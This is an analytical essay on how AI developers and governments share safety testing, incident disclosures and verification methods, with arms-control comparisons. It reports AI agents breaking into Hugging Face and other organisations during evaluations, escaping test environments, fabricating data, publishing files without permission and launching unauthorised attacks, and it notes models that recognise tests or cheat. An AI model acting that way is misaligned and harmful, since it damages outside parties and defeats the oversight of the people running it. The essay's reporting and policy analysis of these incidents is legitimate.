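One of the clearest differences was in how the models handled questions they could not answer. The Claude models declined up to 70% of these, according to AINews' *OpenAI and Anthropic share models for joint AI safety testing*. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini tried to answer far more often and made up more facts. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that the best balance was probably in between. A company that tests only its own models could easily miss this difference because it has nothing to compare its refusal rate with.

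Each company took a modest risk in the exercise by letting its main competitor publish criticism of its products. But the tests found faults in both companies' models, so neither was likely to lose many customers to the other. The tests also covered only models already on sale, which any customer could have probed, and showed nothing about either company's more advanced internal systems.

Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which prohibit using Claude to build competing products. Zaremba said the two events were unrelated. Sharing access is still sensitive, because a competitor that can test a model for faults can also study or copy it.

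Zaremba and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, both wanted to repeat the exercise with more models and more tests. In early 2026 the companies' lawyers worked on a legally binding version. The Information made the terms public that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models to look for weaknesses and hidden dangers, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

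There is no good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the agreement to test each other's AI models. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* that a person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal before July. Both companies declined to comment. Some newspapers described the negotiations as still under way in September. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies abandoned the deal, but relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting, which gave no reason for the decision.

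Even if signed, the deal would have excluded unreleased models, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news report. Those were the models that worried people most, and unreleased OpenAI models broke into another company's systems that July. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, proposed in September that competitors check one another's models before release. That would cover more of the danger, but it would also show each company what its competitors were about to sell.

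### Who told whom about the 2026 incidents

During an internal evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers publish and download AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The incident is a good test of disclosure because it embarrassed OpenAI and harmed an outside company.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
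|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| By 24 July | The press reports OpenAI's role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood publish their own |

The victim disclosed the attack publicly four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were the likely attackers. Transformer's weekly AI briefing, *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls*, described OpenAI's role on 24 July, so the news came out within days of the discovery. OpenAI took longer to notice its role, about a week from the end of the attack. An agreement to warn competitors would not have helped during that week, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to warn them about.

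Anthropic took longer, disclosing on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations. The earliest break-in was in April. It disclosed a fourth case in September. By the end of that month, Meta had also reported that a model had reached beyond its test environment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the Hugging Face incident set off a wave of such admissions, including one about an Australian government website.

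About three months passed between Anthropic's first incident and its disclosure. The delay is evidence of poor monitoring if Anthropic did not notice the break-in until July, or evidence about its honesty if it knew in April and waited. A competitor deciding how far to trust Anthropic would want to know which happened, so the date a company discovers an incident matters as much as the date it announces one.

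The timing also affects how much these admissions reveal about the companies. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident secret. Anthropic spoke up when OpenAI was attracting most of the criticism, which probably made Anthropic's admission less damaging than it would have been in June. The admission was still somewhat damaging, and a company that cared only about its reputation might have said nothing.

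OpenAI has also admitted to failures that outsiders probably would not have discovered. An agent that could not retrieve some data during training made it up, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Another agent put files on the internet without permission so that it could cite them in an answer. These failures are small, but admitting them is better evidence of openness than a confession that follows a public attack, when victims can reveal what happened.

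Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents remain undisclosed. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That count may include minor events, and no court has tested the claim yet. It is also unclear whether any developer warned the others through the Frontier Model Forum, because the Forum does not publish what its members tell each other.

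### Why companies hold back

Developers worry that detailed safety findings will help their competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because the companies feared for their trade secrets. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic serán investigados por prácticas internas de privacidad y seguridad* (2026) reported that the measures they discussed included supervising the evaluators and barring anyone reviewing one company's models from working on another's at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets, but it would also stop evaluators from taking what they learned about a safeguard at one company to another.

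Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said its existing evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publication decisions, although it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators until they had more experience with its models. OpenAI said it normally removed confidential information and did not seek to approve whole reports.

The terms that OpenAI agreed in November with Apollo Research, one of its four outside evaluators, show what a compromise can look like. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets them out:

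- Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess.
- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.
- Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

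A competitor reading Apollo's report would therefore know roughly where the gaps were, which is much better than not being told about them. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

A warning from a competitor also creates legal risk for the company that receives it. If Anthropic told OpenAI in writing that a model was unsafe, and OpenAI released it anyway, anyone the model harmed could use the warning in court. Musk said "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan concludes that voluntary cross-testing is unstable because only the companies that take part build up a record of known risks.

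This is a strong argument for making such testing compulsory, but it leaves out the benefit of a warning, which is that a company that fixes the fault may avoid both the harm and the lawsuit. Even so, a lawyer is likely to give more weight to a letter that could be used in court than to an accident that might never happen.

Antitrust law is the remaining obstacle, and the disagreement over it partly concerns what companies want to coordinate. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, sees no need for a waiver, but Amodei has worried that cooperation between leading companies could break the law. After Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei's call to pace development, paying subscribers brought a class action on 20 September.

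Lehane's and Amodei's positions are easier to reconcile if Lehane means exchanging warnings and Amodei means agreeing to slow down, which carries more legal risk. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared jailbreaks since 2025 without an antitrust exemption, under an arrangement their lawyers designed to comply with the law.

The narrow exemption proposed by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would cover information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. In September someone familiar with the bill said it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which called the odds of any AI proposal passing that year slim. As described, the exemption would mostly protect sharing that already carries the least legal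 risk. It would reassure cautious lawyers, but companies that wanted to agree on limits would still lack protection.

### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set common rules as well as exchange information. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. By September the three companies were planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

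*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by Li Jia, gives the most detailed account of the authority's intended work, based on The Information's reporting. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The founders had not decided whether it would run tests itself. Some of them thought CAISI, the government's testing body, had too few resources for the job.

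Common reporting rules could make shared information more useful. If one developer reports every attempt by a model to leave its test environment and another reports only successful break-ins, the more careful company will look more dangerous. An agreed definition of a reportable incident would keep companies from looking worse because they were candid, provided someone checked that they followed it.

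The authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI companies plan to start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Expulsion would be little threat to an AI company that could stay in business without belonging to the authority.

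The three companies had first wanted the government involved. According to Li, a draft executive order for a public-private body stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had not set out its enforcement powers. In late September they were still discussing candidates for chief executive and had not settled who could join. Meta and many developers of open-weight models would be outside the first round of evaluations, though the rules could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

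Some competitors suspect that the plan is meant to keep them out of the market. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He said he accepted the need for rules but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call for AI safety alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which is consistent with his stated support for rules.

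Shared standards can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. Suppose certifying a model costs $20 million. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, but 10% for one that takes in $200 million, and the smaller company may give up on building the most capable models.

Lehane answers worries about coordination by saying that companies in other industries, such as airlines, have long helped each other on safety. Supporters can add that the authority would evaluate only models above a capability threshold, so most small developers would pay nothing. Both points have some force, but airlines also answer to public regulators, and the companies that run the authority would choose the threshold. Gomez's accusation would be much weaker if smaller developers could vote on the rules and an outside body set the threshold.

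### A registry of incidents

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. They said developers should at first keep such systems off outside networks and under independent oversight. The body would set standards for containing the systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which it would eventually make public. The scientists argued that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough.

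A registry could solve some of the problems that the summer's incidents exposed. If companies had to record when an incident happened, when they discovered it and whom they told, competitors could distinguish slow detection from concealment. A delay before publication would give developers time to repair a weakness that others might exploit. But a registry can't include incidents that nobody noticed, and a company that expects a lawsuit will be tempted to interpret "significant" narrowly when deciding what to report.

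Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents were mostly engineering failures and do not show that AI threatens human existence. That is a reasonable reading of several of them, since the test environments were badly secured. But it is a weak argument against a registry, because other engineers can learn to avoid the same failures.

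*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that Altman has backed a formal process for disclosing serious incidents to the government, and that OpenAI has proposed common international standards for classifying, tracking and reporting them. But OpenAI would let each government decide how to use the standards, and says they should not automatically become a system for licensing models.

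Governments disagree about who should run such a system. On the day the scientists published their letter, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told a conference in Singapore that countries could not rely on ad hoc arrangements for reporting incidents. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that the US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the same conference that cybersecurity could not be handed over to slow-moving international institutions. Without American support, an international registry could not make most of the leading developers report to it.

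## What do friendly governments share about AI safety, and has it lasted?

Some governments already share methods for testing AI, though their group is smaller than any international registry would need. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AISI also tests American companies' models before release. Members have continued to exchange methods through the disputes of 2026, but that September the US government interrupted Britain's early access to the American models.

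### How the network dropped the word "safety"

Britain and the United States began working together before the network existed. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to AISI. Later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

In February 2025 Britain changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name, and in June the American institute became CAISI. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes CAISI's new mandate as focused on national security. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego where Britain took over as coordinator.

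In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The digital policy project CADE, in *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, saw a move from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks to rigorous, comparable measurement. Neither mentioned politics, but the new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, published the network's list of agreed practices on its website in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

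The network has little organisation of its own. The think tank IAPS proposed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that members jointly fund a secretariat to keep the work going. Instead, Britain coordinates the network for 2026, so its work depends heavily on one government's staff and interest.

### Same model, different results

The network ran joint exercises mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries would get the same result from the same test.

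| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Britain, Singapore and the United States | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages |
| Early 2025 | Every member except the United States | The safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu |
| July 2025 | Every member except the United States | AI agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

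In the exercise on languages, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had both an AI model and human reviewers judge the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, but the AI judge's reliability also varied by language, so an institute that relied on it alone could have mistaken a grading error for a weak safeguard.

The number of attempts a model gets can matter even more. Suppose a model completes a hacking task 30% of the time. An institute that gives it one attempt will report about 30%, while one that gives it five attempts and counts any success will report about 83%, because the chance of five failures in a row is 17% (0.7⁵). If an international agreement required developers to stop at 50%, the two institutes would disagree about whether the model had reached the limit, even though both had tested it honestly.

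The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which members completed in July, tries to prevent such disagreements. It gives outside evaluators advice on tests that software grades automatically:

- Grade every model's answers by the same criteria. Prompts may differ between models, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do.
- Keep the questions used for adjusting prompts separate from those used for the final score. With 200 questions, an evaluator might explore with 4, adjust the prompts on 150 and report the score on the other 46.
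- Record the model's version, its settings, the company hosting it and the full log of each test. Different hosts can run the same model with materially different capabilities.
- Read the logs for signs of cheating, such as looking up answers online, and for signs that the model has recognised the test, since it may then behave differently.

Another institute could use such a record to find out why its own result differed. This helps governments trust each other, because a difference in method can otherwise look like dishonesty.

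The document leaves out most of the tests that would matter for an agreement on dangerous AI, including attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of agents, measures of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they could not do alone. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives governments no guidance on when a score should stop a release. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will pay particular attention to agents next.

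The members are also still working out how much to tell each other. Canada's institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should disclose enough for others to understand and trust their results. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian institute would withhold sensitive material such as test questions about biological weapons and details of how to defeat safeguards.

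### How Britain lost early access

Companies had voluntarily let AISI test their models before release, and until the summer of 2026 it usually got what it needed. A British minister said in a House of Lords debate in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The British government asked for an exemption, and a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The US government later eased the restrictions. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the episode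 as part of a turn towards ad hoc control by an administration that had generally favoured deregulation.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic had never left the institute out of its pre-release tests until then. British officials worried that American technology companies were becoming more protectionist.

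A different explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request the next day.

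The American reason makes some sense, because early access lets defenders start repairs sooner. Britain wanted the models partly for the same purpose, and two government pilots there used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Sharing a model also creates another place it could leak or escape from. AISI had recently disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, although the official quoted by Politico did not mention this.

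The interruption to testing was narrower than the headlines suggested. Press reports name only one withheld model, Mythos 5.1. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, AISI's director told a parliamentary committee in a letter that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September. Four days after Politico's report, AISI published its finding that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

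Still, missing Mythos 5.1 mattered because its relaxed safeguards made it easier to misuse. The European Union's cybersecurity agency did not get it either. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the agency had only just received Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic first offered access.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico revealed the US government's request, the Telegraph reported that the government had reversed it. Rozen, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, saw this as a softer American stance on international safety work. She also reported that Trump's new AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents, so US policy may have been changing for reasons largely unrelated to Britain.

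Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the change on 12 October but announced no written terms. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest generation of models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

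Access came back quickly, which suggests that Washington valued the relationship somewhat. But this happened after a minister lobbied for it, and nothing made public would prevent another interruption. Even after three years of testing, the US government did not exempt Britain in June or trust it with Mythos 5.1 in September. One would expect more trust by then if trust grows with experience.

The exchange of methods held up much better. In July, weeks after the United States had refused Britain an exemption, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. The network completed its guidance on automated tests the same month. Neither project required the United States to share an unreleased American model, so both were easy to continue. The allies kept sharing work that revealed little about American capabilities, as one would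 expect if safety methods are easier to share than capability information.

### A shared evidence base

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a common summary of the research on AI risks. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 countries, including China, nominated members of the panel that advises the writers, so participation extends well beyond the network's membership. The report describes the evidence, including where experts disagree, and leaves policy to governments.

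A shared description of a danger could make governments keener on mutual restraint, as explained in the section on trust. But a government can accept the report without changing its policies, and its advisers on the panel do not decide what it does. Wide participation is good evidence that rivals can discuss the science together, but weak evidence that the report has made any of them more cautious.

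Through the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting framework based on the code. The OECD asks developers a common set of questions about how they identify risks, test and secure their models, and handle incidents, and it publishes the answers.

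Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had submitted reports by April 2025. Their answers to common questions are easier to compare than unrelated policy documents would be. However, the companies describe their own practices, and no outside auditor checks the answers. A company's statement that it tests for dangerous capabilities is much less informative than a test log that another institute could examine.

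### Can a group of friends set rules for everyone?

Supporters of starting with like-minded states hope that other states will later adopt the practices this first group develops. One precedent is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries set up in 1987 to limit exports of missile technology. It now has 35 members, including Russia, which joined in 1995. China has never joined but has promised to follow some of the rules.

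This is better evidence than either case above, because a practice that began among friends spread to former and current rivals. But Russia joined after the Cold War ended, and China made its promises under pressure from American sanctions. Membership also brought standing in a trade that many governments cared about. Joining the network offers a country much less, since anyone can download and use its guidance.

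In July 2026 the network had the same ten members as at its founding. Britain signed agreements that year with Australia, which was already a member, and Germany, which was already represented through the European Union. Membership may not be the best measure of the network's influence, though, because a Chinese laboratory could adopt its methods without joining. That would help, since two governments that record their tests the same way have fewer technical details to argue about.

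Critics worry that a group of allies will deepen the division between blocs. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes advanced models and chips as new instruments of American influence, and says the White House now judges partners by how they help the United States win the AI race. If early access becomes a reward for loyalty, rivals will see safety testing as part of an alliance. For example, AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. They may well be right, but a Chinese official has an obvious reason to doubt a conclusion reached by two allied governments. Publishing the settings and logs would do more to address that doubt than another ally's endorsement.

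The other objection is that the network lacks the states that matter. China is not a member, and its only exchanges with American officials take place elsewhere. The United States is a member, but it did not take part in either joint exercise in 2025 and has shown that it will restrict its allies' access. This objection is strong if the aim is to limit the most powerful models, since the other members cannot do that alone. It is weaker if the aim is better testing, because Kenya and South Korea have good reason to check safeguards in Kiswahili and Korean whatever the United States and China decide.

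### Middle powers and the G20

LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, propose that countries outside the two AI superpowers use access to their markets as leverage. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union. These countries would admit AI products only if the developers accepted pre-release testing and independent audits. They would also pool money for safety institutes, share test facilities and set up common systems for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want the group to have a joint programme ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

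Countries would have more leverage over AI companies if they set conditions together. If each of ten countries supplied 3% of a company's revenue, the company might leave one country rather than accept its conditions, but it would be much more reluctant to give up 30%. But the US government can also keep American models out of these markets, as it did in June. A coalition that needs American AI more than American companies need its customers would have little leverage. Members would also be tempted to leave the group in return for early access. Pooled test facilities look more achievable because they would be useful even without concessions from Washington.

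Britain is trying to lead a broader effort. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that the country could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that this will be the main focus of Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. According to The National, the government wants to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", and Burnham planned to outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026.

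The G20 has the members the network lacks, including China, India, Brazil and South Africa. It also works by consensus, so one government can block a statement. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Willing governments could go ahead without him, but their agreement would look much like the Paris call of November, which neither the United States nor China signed.

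Britain's dependence on American models makes its role as a broker harder. Some British politicians want Burnham to regulate American developers more strictly, but Washington could respond by cutting off AISI's access again. China may also doubt that a country dependent on American models can be neutral. Britain could reduce both problems by first seeking a written agreement on testing that sets out when a partner's institute gets a model, how it must secure it, and how much notice a government must give before withdrawing access. The United States might accept such an agreement more readily than global rules, and its partners would have a firmer assurance than a minister's confidence.

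## What can rivals share or inspect without giving away secrets?

In 2026 the US government briefly asked companies to withhold new AI models from Britain, one of its closest allies. Rivals have more to hide from each other than allies do, but they also need more proof that the other side is keeping its word, and that proof usually requires some form of inspection.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but disagreed about how many inspections to allow. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes need to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a seismologist. Both were political judgements about how much doubt a government would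 accept, and every visit was also a chance to spy. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

### How inspection can rule out a deal

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states rarely agree to limit arms when limits would save both sides the money they waste on arms races. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough, because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. The other side would then notice cheating at once and would not need to rely on trust.

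States rarely agree to inspections by rivals because inspectors see more than they came to see. A team looking for banned missiles at an air base also learns how well the base is guarded and how many of its aircraft can fly. Inspections must therefore be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and use what it has learned.

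These requirements can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. State A inspects state B, and t is the chance that A catches B if B cheats. More intrusive inspection raises t. B gains 6 by cheating undetected and loses 4 if caught, so B has no incentive to cheat as long as 6(1 − t) is no more than 4t, which requires t to be at least 0.6. A gets 5 from keeping the deal and 2 + 6t from breaking it and using its inspectors' knowledge against B. A will keep the deal only if 2 + 6t is no more than 5, so t can be at most 0.5.

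| | Inspection needed to stop B cheating | Most inspection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 60% | 50% | No |
| Inspectors learn less that is useful, so A gets 2 + 4t | 60% | 75% | Yes, from 60% to 75% |
| Cheating is less tempting, so B gains 3 | 43% | 50% | Yes, from 43% to 50% |

With the original numbers, no level of inspection works, even if both states would prefer a deal to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman show that when inspection reveals nothing A can exploit, a deal is always possible, however tempting cheating may be. When inspection does reveal such things, A no longer has to trust B to comply, but B has to trust A not to use what it finds.

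Historical cases include Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed weaknesses in its forces, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers had more success limiting large warships, because spies could check how many each country was building.

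These cases are good evidence that governments worry about the trade-off, but it is harder to tell how often that worry decided the outcome, because a government that intends to cheat will also complain that inspectors are spies. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics. She argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try an agreement, with either light monitoring or intensive inspections.

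### Why AI is a hard case

The technology affects how severe the trade-off is. Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe focus on how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they also see more that has nothing to do with the agreement when the technology is widely used.

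| | Military uses look different | Military uses look the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles: by the 1970s satellites could tell them from space rockets, and the superpowers limited them | Nuclear fuel: inspectors must enter the plants, but learn little about the rest of a country's forces |
| **Many uses** | Warships: governments could limit them without opening their shipyards to inspectors | Cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: states have no inspection system for either |

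Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the hardest technologies to limit by agreement. Nothing on the outside of an AI system shows whether it plans deliveries or air strikes, and an inspector who studied it closely enough to find out might also learn how to copy it. They suggest limiting how states use such technologies instead of which ones they possess, since the effects of an attack are easier to observe than the software behind it. But states can detect violations of such limits only after the damage is done.

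Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, sees more promise in monitoring the computers that train AI. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a large industrial site that needs power and cooling, and only a few suppliers can equip it. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it. The agreement would warn each side of the other's progress without limiting what either could build.

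Even this modest agreement would expose sensitive information. To confirm the size of a training run, the monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. They could then work out how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret government work. They might also learn how a leading laboratory organises training, one of its most valuable commercial secrets.

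Better monitoring technology is of limited help because software that can detect a banned training run in a stream of records can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The records last, so the inspected country has to consider what its rival's future AI might extract from them. If it hands over less, opponents of the agreement in the rival country can call the agreement unverifiable and demand more access, which makes the inspected country even more nervous.

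Daley proposes a partial remedy he calls filterability. The monitoring system would separate the answer the inspectors need from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the system had collected and kept. In the example above, this would let B safely allow more inspection. He admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state.

### Which research can rivals share?

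Rivals can also cooperate on research before they agree to any inspections. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues assess four research areas for four risks. Cooperation could speed up progress on dangerous AI, give one rival an advantage over the other, or expose secrets. A partner could also use it to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

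| Area | Why sharing can be safe | What could go wrong | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They confirm what a developer has already claimed, such as how much computing power it used | Partners may learn about each other's chips and security, or build in a way to fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols and good practice | They write down what both sides already know | Governments and companies may bend the standards in their own favour | Easier |
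| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | General software for running tests gives away little | The same tools can speed up ordinary AI research, and a partner could misuse shared computers | Harder |
| Evaluations of models | Tests for false or biased answers need no secrets | Tests of dangerous abilities may contain secrets or show how to get more out of a model | Harder |

Sharing evaluations is risky partly because it can reveal ways to improve a model's performance. Evaluators look for these to find out what a model can do at its best, and a rival can use them in its own products. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tests, and some developers have since built the instruction into their models.

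Bucknall and colleagues rate each area only as "easier" or "harder", and they say that rivals need not avoid the harder ones. Differences within an area can matter more than its rating. Two governments could share a test for biased answers with little risk, even though evaluations are rated harder. Verification is rated easier, but designing a secure chip together would require detailed knowledge of each other's hardware. The study also compares risks but not benefits, so an exchange could be safe mainly because it achieves very little.

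Sharing a protocol for reporting incidents can be much less risky than sharing a detailed test of whether a model has dangerous biological knowledge, with its questions and marked answers. The protocol says what counts as an incident, whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail.

| | Incident protocol | Detailed biological test |
|---|---|---|
| What does a rival learn? | Which events the other side considers serious and how it handles them | Which knowledge the other side's experts consider most dangerous |
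| Does it speed up capability? | Hardly at all | Possibly, because a developer could use the test to measure progress towards the ability it is meant to detect |
| Does it open a route to harm? | Not by itself | Yes, if the material reaches someone who wants to misuse it |

The reporting protocol is safe to share because it is a blank form. A completed report is more sensitive because it can reveal a model's abilities and its developer's defences. Governments could first report the date, the type of incident and whether the danger was over, then give technical details only if the other country needed them to protect itself. Sending an embarrassing report could show a government's sincerity more convincingly than agreeing on the form, because the government would be accepting some harm to itself.

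Governments can also explain how they run the biological test while withholding its questions, much as Canada's AI institute has proposed. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure testing environments that keep the test data private. If these environments prove reliable, one country might be able to run its test on another's model without revealing the questions.

### How could anyone check a promise about AI?

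Countries that agree to limit or declare large training runs need ways to check whether each other's declared computers are being used as stated, and whether there are others that haven't been declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to do this. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The other three rely on equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs of activity such as power use.

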